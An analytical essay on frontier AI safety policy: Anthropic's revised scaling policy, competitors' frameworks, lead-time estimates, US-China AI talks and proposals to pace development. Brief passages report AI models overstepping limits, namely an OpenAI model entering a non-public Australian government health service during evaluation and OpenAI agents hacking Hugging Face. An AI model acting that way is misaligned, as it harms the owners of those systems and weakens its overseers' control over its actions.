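Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) presents the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which each party's sensible choice depends on what the others do. It argues that the total risk from AI depends on every developer. If one pauses while others go ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence the outcome. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are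 blazing ahead".

The argument contains a weaker claim, that one company's contribution to the risk is small, and a stronger one, that pausing alone would do harm. Suppose that five developers each add one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe. If one pauses and the other four carry on as before, the total falls from five points to four, so the pause helps, though less than people might hope. The pause does harm only if it makes the other four more dangerous, by more than a quarter of a point each on average. The old escape clause relied only on the weaker claim. If all five developers reasoned that way, all five would continue and the total would stay at five points.

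Anthropic's new argument depends on the stronger claim, which is plausible for a pause of several years but much less so for one of several weeks. After several years, the company might lack both customers and the advanced models that some safety research requires. In the short run, though, the delay Anthropic began in November 2026 increased its safety research. During the delay, the company moved dozens of engineers from building capabilities to safety, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

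### Company plans and industry-wide recommendations

Since February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has listed what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies and, separately, what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The table summarises three of the four thresholds in Version 3.4 (2026), the latest known version.

| Ability of the model | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
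|---|---|---|
| Helps people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Keep or improve its present filters, access controls and security | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replaces the rare experts needed to design new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on early detection | The same argument for well-resourced groups, with security good enough to resist them |
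| Automates or dramatically speeds up AI research | Log and analyse all critical development work, pursue ambitious security projects, and publish reports with outside review | The same argument for state-backed attackers and for the developer's own staff, including its chief executive |

Anthropic expects to meet the standard it proposes for the industry on known weapons. Its commitment is weaker for automated research, where it thinks the danger is greatest. It promises only to try to lead the industry there, and says it can't guarantee the safety of AI that advanced.

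The recommended level of security also depends on which other developers take part in a shared safety regime. Anthropic suggests that developers under a credible industry-wide regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their model weights. Each developer outside the regime is another potential thief, which makes caution more burdensome for those inside it.

The list of steps Anthropic will take alone still has some substance. In February, Anthropic set itself the goal of finding ways past its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined, by 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the outsiders' results from April to September. Unlike most framework promises, this goal had a deadline and a measure of success. But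 Anthropic calls such goals public targets rather than hard commitments, and it judges for itself whether it has met them.

If Anthropic decides that the industry is creating a high level of risk but goes ahead partly because its own models add little to it, its next risk report must compare its capabilities and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, and describe what it did to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission, must both approve the report. These requirements make it harder for Anthropic to use the argument quietly. Anthropic must also publish what it knows about competitors' safeguards, though it will know very little about those of a company such as Moonshot.

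### Three promises that depend on rivals

Appendix A of the policy contains three commitments that depend on what competitors do. Two apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

| Anthropic's name for the situation | What it must know | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its significant lead |
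| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can argue convincingly that it has contained the risk | To match or exceed their protection, and delay until it can |
| General upleveling | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to catch up, without necessarily delaying |

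The leader's promise requires evidence about what rivals can build. Open-weight releases provide some of that evidence, so Chinese developers are easier to assess in this respect than American companies that keep their best models in-house. The other two promises require evidence about rivals' safeguards, which a developer without a framework or published tests does not provide.

The missing evidence matters most for Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors, because the promise applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence about "every" competitor that is about to have highly capable models. If OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek are all at that point, and only DeepSeek fails to publish a convincing safety argument, the promise does not require Anthropic to match any of them, even if DeepSeek is in fact careful.

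General upleveling is easier to trigger because one open competitor is enough, even one without a framework. Moonshot described how it filtered cyber material out of its training data and reported that this achieved little. If a competitor reported a better result in the same way, Anthropic could be obliged to try the technique. A framework without test results, however, would show only that a competitor intended to use a safeguard.

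None of the three promises requires a delay when several developers are close together and at least one is careless or silent, which is the race Anthropic said it was preparing for. In April 2026 the company added that it might pause in situations the appendix does not cover. The current version says it would "strongly consider" doing so, but a foreign developer deciding whether to hold back can't rely on that.

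### Whether the promises already apply

Anthropic has found it hard to define the point at which a model becomes highly capable. In February 2026, a model qualified if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. By July the company had revised the definition twice. A model now qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if progress reaches both twice the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and twice the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to the research. Automation must plausibly account for much of this doubling, and the doubling must look likely to lead to further acceleration.

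METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal work and published their findings on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they estimated that the company's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The estimate is just below the doubling threshold, and the interval extends well to either side of it. METR's Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz.

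Anthropic's own position is harder to establish. In an amended filing for its stock market flotation, the company warned that it might soon reach the threshold but said that none of its current models had, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. When it released Mythos 5.2 that month, it again decided that the model had not reached the threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, rejects that decision as incompatible with METR's findings, although he notes that METR's estimate concerned a different, newer internal model.

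Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that by 10 November the filing had changed from "may imminently meet" to "has met", and that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. This is weak evidence because an AI wrote the article, relying on another organisation's account of the filing and on the headline and opening of a Financial Times story. The reported change could still be consistent with the Mythos decision if it concerned an unreleased model.

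If Anthropic has crossed the threshold, the appendix applies to an existing model. Anthropic would struggle to claim the lead, because OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards its own AI researcher. Anthropic would also struggle to show that every close competitor has contained the risk. The only promise in force would probably be general upleveling, the weakest of the three.

### Competitor clauses in other frameworks

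OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also make some of their safety commitments depend on what other developers do. Under its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

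Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that some precautions do much less good unless the whole field adopts them, and that its own adoption "may depend" on whether others do too. It set no procedure for deciding this. Meta doesn't need a separate clause about competitors, because its "uniquely enable" condition stops applying, without any announcement, once a rival has released an equally dangerous model.

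OpenAI's clause is the best of these three for outsiders because they can see both the rival's release and OpenAI's announcement. It is also the easiest for a foreign developer to trigger. For example, OpenAI could have cited Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 as the reason for an adjustment, though it is not known to have done so.

These clauses can lower a company's duties when a rival is careless, whereas Anthropic's appendix raises its duties when there is evidence that a rival is cautious. A rival that discloses nothing about its safety practices therefore doesn't trigger Anthropic's extra duties, but OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta remain free to suspect that it is careless.

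Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index accused companies of moving the goalposts. The charge is reasonable when a company changes a standard just as its models approach it, as Anthropic did with its definition of automated research. Anthropic replies that the concept has been difficult to turn into a test, and the July revision did settle a real ambiguity by specifying that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes, so that overall progress stays constant. That reading is defensible, though more permissive than the alternative.

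### A broken promise or a corrected mistake

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and advocated the rewrite, thinks the earlier strategy of specific commitments was a mistake and that ambitious public goals work better. He also argues that Anthropic never bound itself irrevocably, because it could revise the policy and had always warned that it might if other developers did not make similar commitments.

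The old policy's text supports Karnofsky on the second point, but it does so in a footnote, which influences readers less than a headline. He accepts that people could easily get the impression of a binding promise. Some outsiders remember employees telling them that the company was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers.

Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic for announcing the change before it needed to break the promise, but he thinks the company broke promises that people had relied on and made it harder for laboratories and governments to trust one another. In a second post on the policy, he calls the new version a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. He also endorses the analyst Peter Wildeford's argument that if Anthropic does not follow, at least while it is ahead, the rules it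 recommends for everyone, its experiment in governing itself has largely failed.

Anthropic can answer that the leader's promise in Appendix A is almost exactly what Wildeford asks for. That answer is incomplete because the promise covers only highly capable models and Anthropic decides whether it has a lead.

GovAI's verdict on the rewrite was mixed. Anthropic took on more reporting duties, including regular risk reports and outside review when it heavily redacts a report on a highly capable model, but it gave up a limit on its conduct. Reporting could make up for part of that loss if customers, employees or officials acted on a report of high risk. It can't replace the limit, because Anthropic is allowed to publish such a report and then proceed.

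Critics also doubt that Anthropic will make sacrifices for safety when it has a choice. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* recounts how Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, listed the abandoned pause among several signs that Anthropic was racing. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, replied with a list of sacrifices the company had made, including delaying a Mythos model, filtering biological requests aggressively, supporting California's SB 53 and refusing to sell to companies based in China. These decisions are better evidence of restraint than a policy document. However, the company chose which ones to list, and rivals could not have predicted most of them because no published rule required them.

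### What a delay would cost

How much a company or country loses by acting alone depends on the size of its lead, which varies with what one measures. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the researcher Sebastian Raschka put the best Chinese open-weight model about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI found a larger gap in cybersecurity.

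If the leading developer stops completely and its competitors continue at their current pace, its lead shrinks by one month for each month it pauses.

| Measure | Lead at the start | After a 2-month delay | After a 5-month delay | After an 8-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | 3 months | 1 month ahead | 2 months behind | 5 months behind |
| Cyber ability | 6–7 months | 4–5 months ahead | 1–2 months ahead | 1–2 months behind |

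A developer could delay for two months and keep its lead on both measures, but after eight months it would have lost both leads. A five-month delay is disputed because the developer would lose its general lead but keep a small one in cyber. Other estimates of the lead could change these results. On CAISI's four-month estimate for GLM-5.3, a five-month delay would put the developer a month behind. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. With a twelve-month lead, a developer could pause for eight months and still be four months ahead.

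The table probably overstates how much lead a developer loses by delaying, because few delays stop all work. Anthropic, for example, continued its smaller-scale research in November. If a third of normal progress continues, a five-month delay reduces the lead by about 3.3 months, which would leave the developer roughly ten days behind in general ability, rather than two months. Holding back a finished model reduces the lead even less, since the staff can build its successor in the meantime.

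Comparing public models may also understate Anthropic's lead over Chinese developers. METR found that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Mythos 5.2, released in November, was a variant of a model whose training ended in August or September. If Chinese developers release their models immediately after training, Anthropic's real lead could be two or three months longer than the public comparison indicates. If they hold models back for as long as Anthropic does, the public comparison is about right. Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how long they wait. Safety frameworks that committed them to report on internal models would help outsiders find out.

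When development is accelerating, each week of delay loses more progress. At METR's estimated rate, a six-week delay would lose Anthropic about as much progress as it used to make in eleven weeks. Whether it would lose that much ground to its rivals depends on how fast they are accelerating too.

But losing the lead isn't always the right measure of harm. If the purpose of a delay is to let software maintainers fix flaws before attackers can use a model, the release of an equally capable open-weight model ends most of the benefit. Epoch AI estimates that this happens after six or seven months. A five-month delay would therefore give defenders most of the available time, while the last month or two of an eight-month delay would do little to prevent misuse. Those extra months could still be worthwhile if the developer needed them to make sure its own model would not deceive or disobey it, because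 a rival's model does not solve that problem.

### The nearest rivals are American

According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic paused for two months, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would therefore probably overtake it before any Chinese developer did. Both publish frameworks, and California can fine either company for violating its own. On this view, the lack of Chinese frameworks is a poor reason to drop a promise to pause.

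The objection is right about short delays. Anthropic has far more information about its closest competitors than about Moonshot or DeepSeek, but it still judged that it could not commit to following its own recommendations. More published frameworks would not have solved that problem, because the American ones contain escape clauses. If Google DeepMind and Anthropic may each base their precautions on what the other does, neither can tell from the other's framework who will hold back first.

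Competition from Chinese developers limits longer delays. If every American company stopped for five months, none would lose ground to another, but by Raschka's measure all of them would be two months behind the best Chinese open-weight model. The lack of Chinese frameworks therefore matters most to American companies that have already managed to coordinate with each other.

Anthropic's recent conduct suggests that a short delay is less damaging than its policy implies. In October 2026, Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* interpreted the company's flotation documents to mean that it would not slow down on its own. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no particular incident had caused the delay and that the company would extend it if safety work had not progressed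 enough. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models and began waiting 14 days before using a newly trained model for AI research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

The six-week delay is shorter than every estimate of the lead over China, though it may be longer than some estimates of the lead over OpenAI. Amodei called the delay a significant concession, but Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day. Share prices move for many reasons, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay, but it is evidence against the belief that they automatically punish delays.

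Amodei presented the delay as a decision to hold the company to a higher standard, not as the application of a promise in Appendix A. Rivals therefore learned that Anthropic is willing to stop for six weeks, but not what would make it stop again. Anthropic also withheld some of METR's findings. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, saying that details of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. That is a good reason to withhold research methods, but it would not justify withholding the conditions for a pause.

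### When a country acts alone

Opponents of national AI rules apply Anthropic's argument to countries. They say that if the United States slows its own companies and China does not, China will take the lead and American caution will achieve nothing. Amodei shares part of this concern. He says authoritarian states must not build AI first, but he also wants federal law to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

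Those two positions are compatible as long as the law delays developers by less than the country's lead. Writing and publishing a safety framework, as California requires, takes almost no time away from research. A compulsory two-month wait before training would use up most of a three-month lead, and a five-month wait would exceed it. The warning about China is therefore a weak argument against disclosure laws and a stronger one against long compulsory pauses.

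A country can also bind all its own developers at once, which a company cannot do. Anthropic risks losing customers to OpenAI if it stops for two months. If a law stopped both, neither would lose to the other, and the general lead over China would still be a month. Because the closest competition is domestic, the United States could remove much of the collective action problem without an agreement with anyone. Amodei similarly says that only law can ensure widespread compliance. The drawback is that governments act slowly. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Anthropic could postpone a training run within weeks, while Illinois will not require its first audits until 2028.

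Defenders of national rules reply that the rules protect the country's own public whatever China does. Requiring developers to test a chatbot before selling it, or to report serious incidents, benefits the people who use it. If the rules cover every model on the domestic market, as the European Union's do, foreign developers must meet them too, so domestic developers are at no disadvantage at home.

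This reply works best for harms that a country can stop at its border or in its own companies' data centres. An American rule could reduce the danger that an American company loses control of a model during internal use. It would do little against an attacker abroad who runs a downloaded Chinese model, or a pathogen released in another country. Domestic rules are still worthwhile even if they reduce only some of the risk, just as one developer's pause can help even though four others carry on.

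China offers some evidence that national rules need not destroy competitiveness. It has had filing rules for chatbots since 2023, yet its best open-weight model is only about three months behind. The evidence is limited because those rules do not restrict the release of weights.

### Export controls

A country can try to slow foreign developers instead of its own. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has changed the rules several times. A country can impose such controls without knowing anything about a rival's safeguards, which makes them attractive when the rival publishes none. Controls can also allow domestic developers to be more cautious without losing their lead. If chip controls lengthened American developers' general lead from three months to six, a five-month delay at home would leave them a month ahead instead of two months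 behind.

The chip shortage that DeepSeek's chief executive described to investors suggests that controls do slow some Chinese training. But a longer lead makes developers safer only if they use it for safety work. If American companies use the extra three months to build more powerful models, the race just continues at a more advanced level. The controls may also leave Chinese laboratories with fewer resources for safety testing, and they cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded.

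American companies disagree about export controls. Amodei named Anthropic's support for them among the choices that had hurt the company in some way, while Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI has stopped supporting them. Anthropic has commercial reasons to favour controls that weaken its Chinese competitors, although it also loses revenue by refusing to sell to companies based in China.

China proposed controls of its own on 16 October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft covers 23 AI technologies, some of which involve models, agents and computing clusters. A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk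 reports that, until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or research papers, and it would simplify licensing for new open-source exports. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro would therefore stay available, and the controls would at first do little about the models that most worry foreign governments.

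Licensing could nevertheless give Beijing a formal decision point before the weights of a dangerous model leave the country, which no leading Chinese developer has offered. Officials could refuse a licence for a model that exceeded a stated level of cyber or biological capability. They could also refuse one to protect a commercial advantage, and a foreign government could not tell which reason applied unless the ministry published its criteria.

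## What governments and companies have proposed and agreed across borders

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI risks and to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Neither had agreed to slow development, and in their public statements neither had asked a company to publish a safety framework. American companies have proposed much more, but their plans mostly begin with developers in democratic countries and leave China for later.

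| Status | Subject | Date | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | Human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons | 2024 | How either side would check |
| Agreed | A government dialogue on AI | May 2026, first session in September | The agenda, and whether companies take part |
| Agreed | A channel for warning of AI incidents | September 2026 | Who staffs it, and what counts as an incident |
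| Agreed, by the American account | Human involvement in major military decisions | November 2026 | What "major" means, and who would monitor it |
| Proposed by the United States | Keeping powerful models from non-state actors | May 2026 | What this would mean for open-weight models |
| Proposed by the United States | Exchanging methods for testing models before release | November 2026 | Whether China accepts |
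| Refused by the United States | Global regulation of AI | November 2026 | Whether this rules out a two-party agreement |
| Dismissed by both governments | An American company's call to slow down | September 2026 | Whether China would consider a limit it had helped to write |

### From Geneva to Washington

The first official talks on AI between the United States and China took place in Geneva in May 2024. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a former American official recalls that China at first had no interest, partly because it resented export controls, but changed its mind when it saw that other countries expected the two powers to lead and that it would give up little by talking. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House and the State Department treated the talks as a specialised channel for managing risk,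 while China saw them as one way to steady the wider relationship, much like earlier talks on climate.

After the Geneva talks, the Chinese and US governments did not formally discuss AI risks again for two years. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the talks with one result, the agreement later in 2024 that humans must control nuclear weapons. The talks therefore failed to influence AI developers, but they may have helped settle one narrow military question.

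President Trump and President Xi agreed to start a new dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026. China's announcement gave no details. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a "protocol" whose main purpose was "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". Taken literally, that goal would require Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek to withhold the weights of their most dangerous models.

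Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took four months to happen. On 20 September he met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and told reporters that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. He did not explain how it would work (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry later described the AI discussion as the first session of the dialogue and said the two sides had held it under their trade consultation mechanism. The officials who negotiate tariffs are therefore also responsible for the AI talks, which makes it easier for a trade dispute to interrupt the talks.

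Trump and Xi confirmed both projects in Washington later that week. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a communication channel for incidents and a dialogue on "risks and benefits", with another exchange by November. Its passage on AI omits Bessent's aim of keeping models from non-state actors, which was the most demanding American request of Chinese developers. The governments may still be discussing that aim in private.

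Xi and Trump described the purpose differently. Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*.

### What the incident channel could do

An AI system can enter computer systems in another country without anyone intending an attack. In June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If a model did the same to a Chinese hospital network, officials in Beijing would see an intrusion from American servers and could easily mistake it for espionage.

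A prompt call from Washington might prevent that mistake, but only if staff at the company notice what the model did and tell the US government, officials decide it is serious enough to report, and someone in Beijing answers. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that the governments have not said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents qualify, or what either side should do after a warning.

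American state laws would help with the first step, but even New York's coming 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is too slow to stop a government from misreading a cyberattack as it happens. Washington would need a quicker arrangement with the companies, but Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that private companies had no part in the plan.

Incidents involving open-weight models are harder to report. When something goes wrong with a closed model, its developer can check its own records. But if a criminal in a third country runs a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3, Z.ai and the Chinese government may not know of anything to report. The channel is therefore better suited to reporting accidents inside American laboratories than misuse of the models that most worry American officials.

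Earlier hotlines also give reason for doubt. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Kimmel recounts in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that the American defence secretary tried an emergency line during the spy balloon crisis of 2023, and the Chinese military did not connect the call. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argues that a notification system can start without trust because both sides have vulnerabilities they don't want exploited by accident. He is probably right about why they agreed to it, but that doesn't show that anyone will answer in a crisis.

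### Shenzhen and after

Bessent set out a fuller American agenda on the eve of the November meetings. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release. This is the closest either government has publicly come to discussing what safety frameworks cover. American officials could use published frameworks to show their counterparts how companies test for biological or cyber risks, while Chinese officials would have to rely on unpublished filings, the Shanghai guidelines or the national guidance. However, China's summary of the dialogue did not list testing among its subjects.

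Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that AI should not take major military actions by itself, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's state news agency, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), gave a more general account in which Xi urged the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding covers military use of AI and places no obligations on the companies that develop it.

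At the same summit, Trump told leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, Yonhap's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit* reports. Fox News reported that day that he said he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The two remarks are compatible if he opposes global bodies but would accept rules written by Washington and Beijing. His remark about Xi is harder to reconcile with his September claim that China wanted to leave AI as it was, so his descriptions of China's position are poor evidence of what Beijing would accept.

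The November exchange promised in Washington may have been the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen. The governments had announced no separate date by 17 November, and no separate session had been reported by early December. Relations had worsened by then. The United States tightened limits on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips on 16 November, and two weeks later it warned American firms about the risks of doing business in China. Beijing called the chip measure "economic coercion" and the warning a smear, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*. Trump and Xi still expected to meet at the G20 summit in Miami later in December.

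### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

Company leaders and employees began to support a coordinated slowdown before governments discussed incidents. In January, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei said they would favour a pause if every competitor joined. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. The employees asked for the means to slow down later, which is a smaller request than an immediate pause, and work on it can begin without China's agreement.

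On 12 September, Amodei went further and argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Two developments had persuaded him: AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face in July. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if companies used the time well.

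The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes the co-founder's plan. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so they could check how it trains and protects its models. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits on unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China. The plan also includes checkpoints that take effect when a model shows specified dangerous capabilities. These resemble the thresholds in a safety framework, except that an outsider would help determine whether a model had crossed one.

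The proposal's first step had more support than the rest. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and said OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators. Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that this did not commit his company to any particular policy.

Embedded evaluators would be a considerable change for a Chinese developer. The analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that current Chinese rules give no independent evaluator a continuing role inside a laboratory. American law gives evaluators no such right either, but two leading American companies have offered this access, and no Chinese company is known to have done so.

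The second step excludes Chinese developers by definition, and the third depends on their government. Amodei also wants the United States to restrict China's supply of chips and chipmaking equipment, protect models from theft, and prevent unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its model on another model's output. His reasoning is consistent, because a larger lead would give American companies more time to be careful. But he is asking China to help enforce a slowdown that would preserve its own disadvantage. Amodei told CBS that a joint "speed limit" on AI progress was a long-term goal and would be very difficult to reach.

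His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), concentrates on principles for legislation and on steps Anthropic was taking by itself. This programme is more practical for the near future, but it does not take the question of China's participation any further than the first essay did.

### OpenAI's limits and Anthropic's reply

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), the limits would rise over time, and a company could pass one only after showing it had adequate safeguards. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

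Such an agreement needs a measure of ability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. As the model reads a passage, it assigns probabilities to possible next words or fragments before seeing the correct one. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the correct ones. A model that typically gives the correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model that gives it one in eight has a perplexity of 8. People can attempt the same task, so perplexity can be used to compare models with humans.

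Anthropic responded on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which its co-founder Jared Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. He also objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies can easily game it, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which makes models more capable without necessarily improving their predictions of text.

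Z.ai's models illustrate the first and third objections. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 have the same base model, so a test of the base would give both the same perplexity, but later training made GLM-5.3 far better at attacking software. A perplexity limit that allowed GLM-5.2 would also have allowed GLM-5.3, even though GLM-5.3 was dangerous enough for Z.ai to delay its release. Perplexity might still work as a measure alongside direct tests of cyber and biological ability.

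A limit on ability and a limit on speed would have different consequences for China. Suppose the best American model is three months ahead of the best Chinese one, and developers in both countries agree to work at half speed. The difference in ability stays the same, but the Chinese developer now needs six months to reach the American model's present level. If they instead agree to a ceiling at that level, the American company can't go beyond it until it shows adequate safeguards. If this takes four months, the Chinese developer catches up in three and then has to meet the same standard.

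A developer that is behind should therefore prefer a ceiling like OpenAI's to a general speed limit, while a government that mainly wants to keep its lead should prefer the speed limit. The ceiling also depends more on everyone joining, because a Chinese company outside the agreement could overtake the American one while it waited.

The table shows what each proposal would ask of Chinese developers.

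| Proposal | What it asks of Chinese developers |
|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Nothing at first; international coordination could later cover them |
| Embedded evaluators, September 2026 | Access for outsiders during training, if they choose to join |
| Coordination among companies in democracies, September 2026 | Nothing, because it excludes them |
| Global coordination, September 2026 | Acceptance of a pace that governments would negotiate |
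| OpenAI's rising limits, November 2026 | Proof of adequate safeguards before passing each limit, if they join |
| Anthropic's reply, December 2026 | Nothing; it concerns how to measure ability |

None of these proposals requires a Chinese developer to publish a safety framework. The omission is especially surprising in OpenAI's plan, because a company that has to show it has adequate safeguards would need to define "adequate", and a framework is the obvious place to do so.

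### The antitrust suit

American companies may face legal trouble even if they coordinate only with one another. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok. The subscribers alleged that company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026).

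The allegation remains unproven, and publicly agreeing with a rival's essay is very different from secretly agreeing to delay products. But the plaintiffs have identified a real difficulty, because competition law generally lets a company decide by itself to release a model later, while rivals that agree to do so together may be illegally restricting supply. Amodei acknowledged in his essay that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

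Published frameworks could partly avoid the problem. If OpenAI states what result would make it stop, Anthropic can read the document and adopt the same rule without discussing it with OpenAI. The rules would be less precise, because neither company could ask the other to change an ambiguous clause. The companies might still face some suspicion, because the subscribers based their case on public statements.

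A government could remove more of the risk by imposing the limit itself, or by issuing clear guidance on what companies may discuss. Most of the competition experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. The White House Accord gives American companies an official setting to discuss common standards, but it is not known to exempt them from antitrust law.

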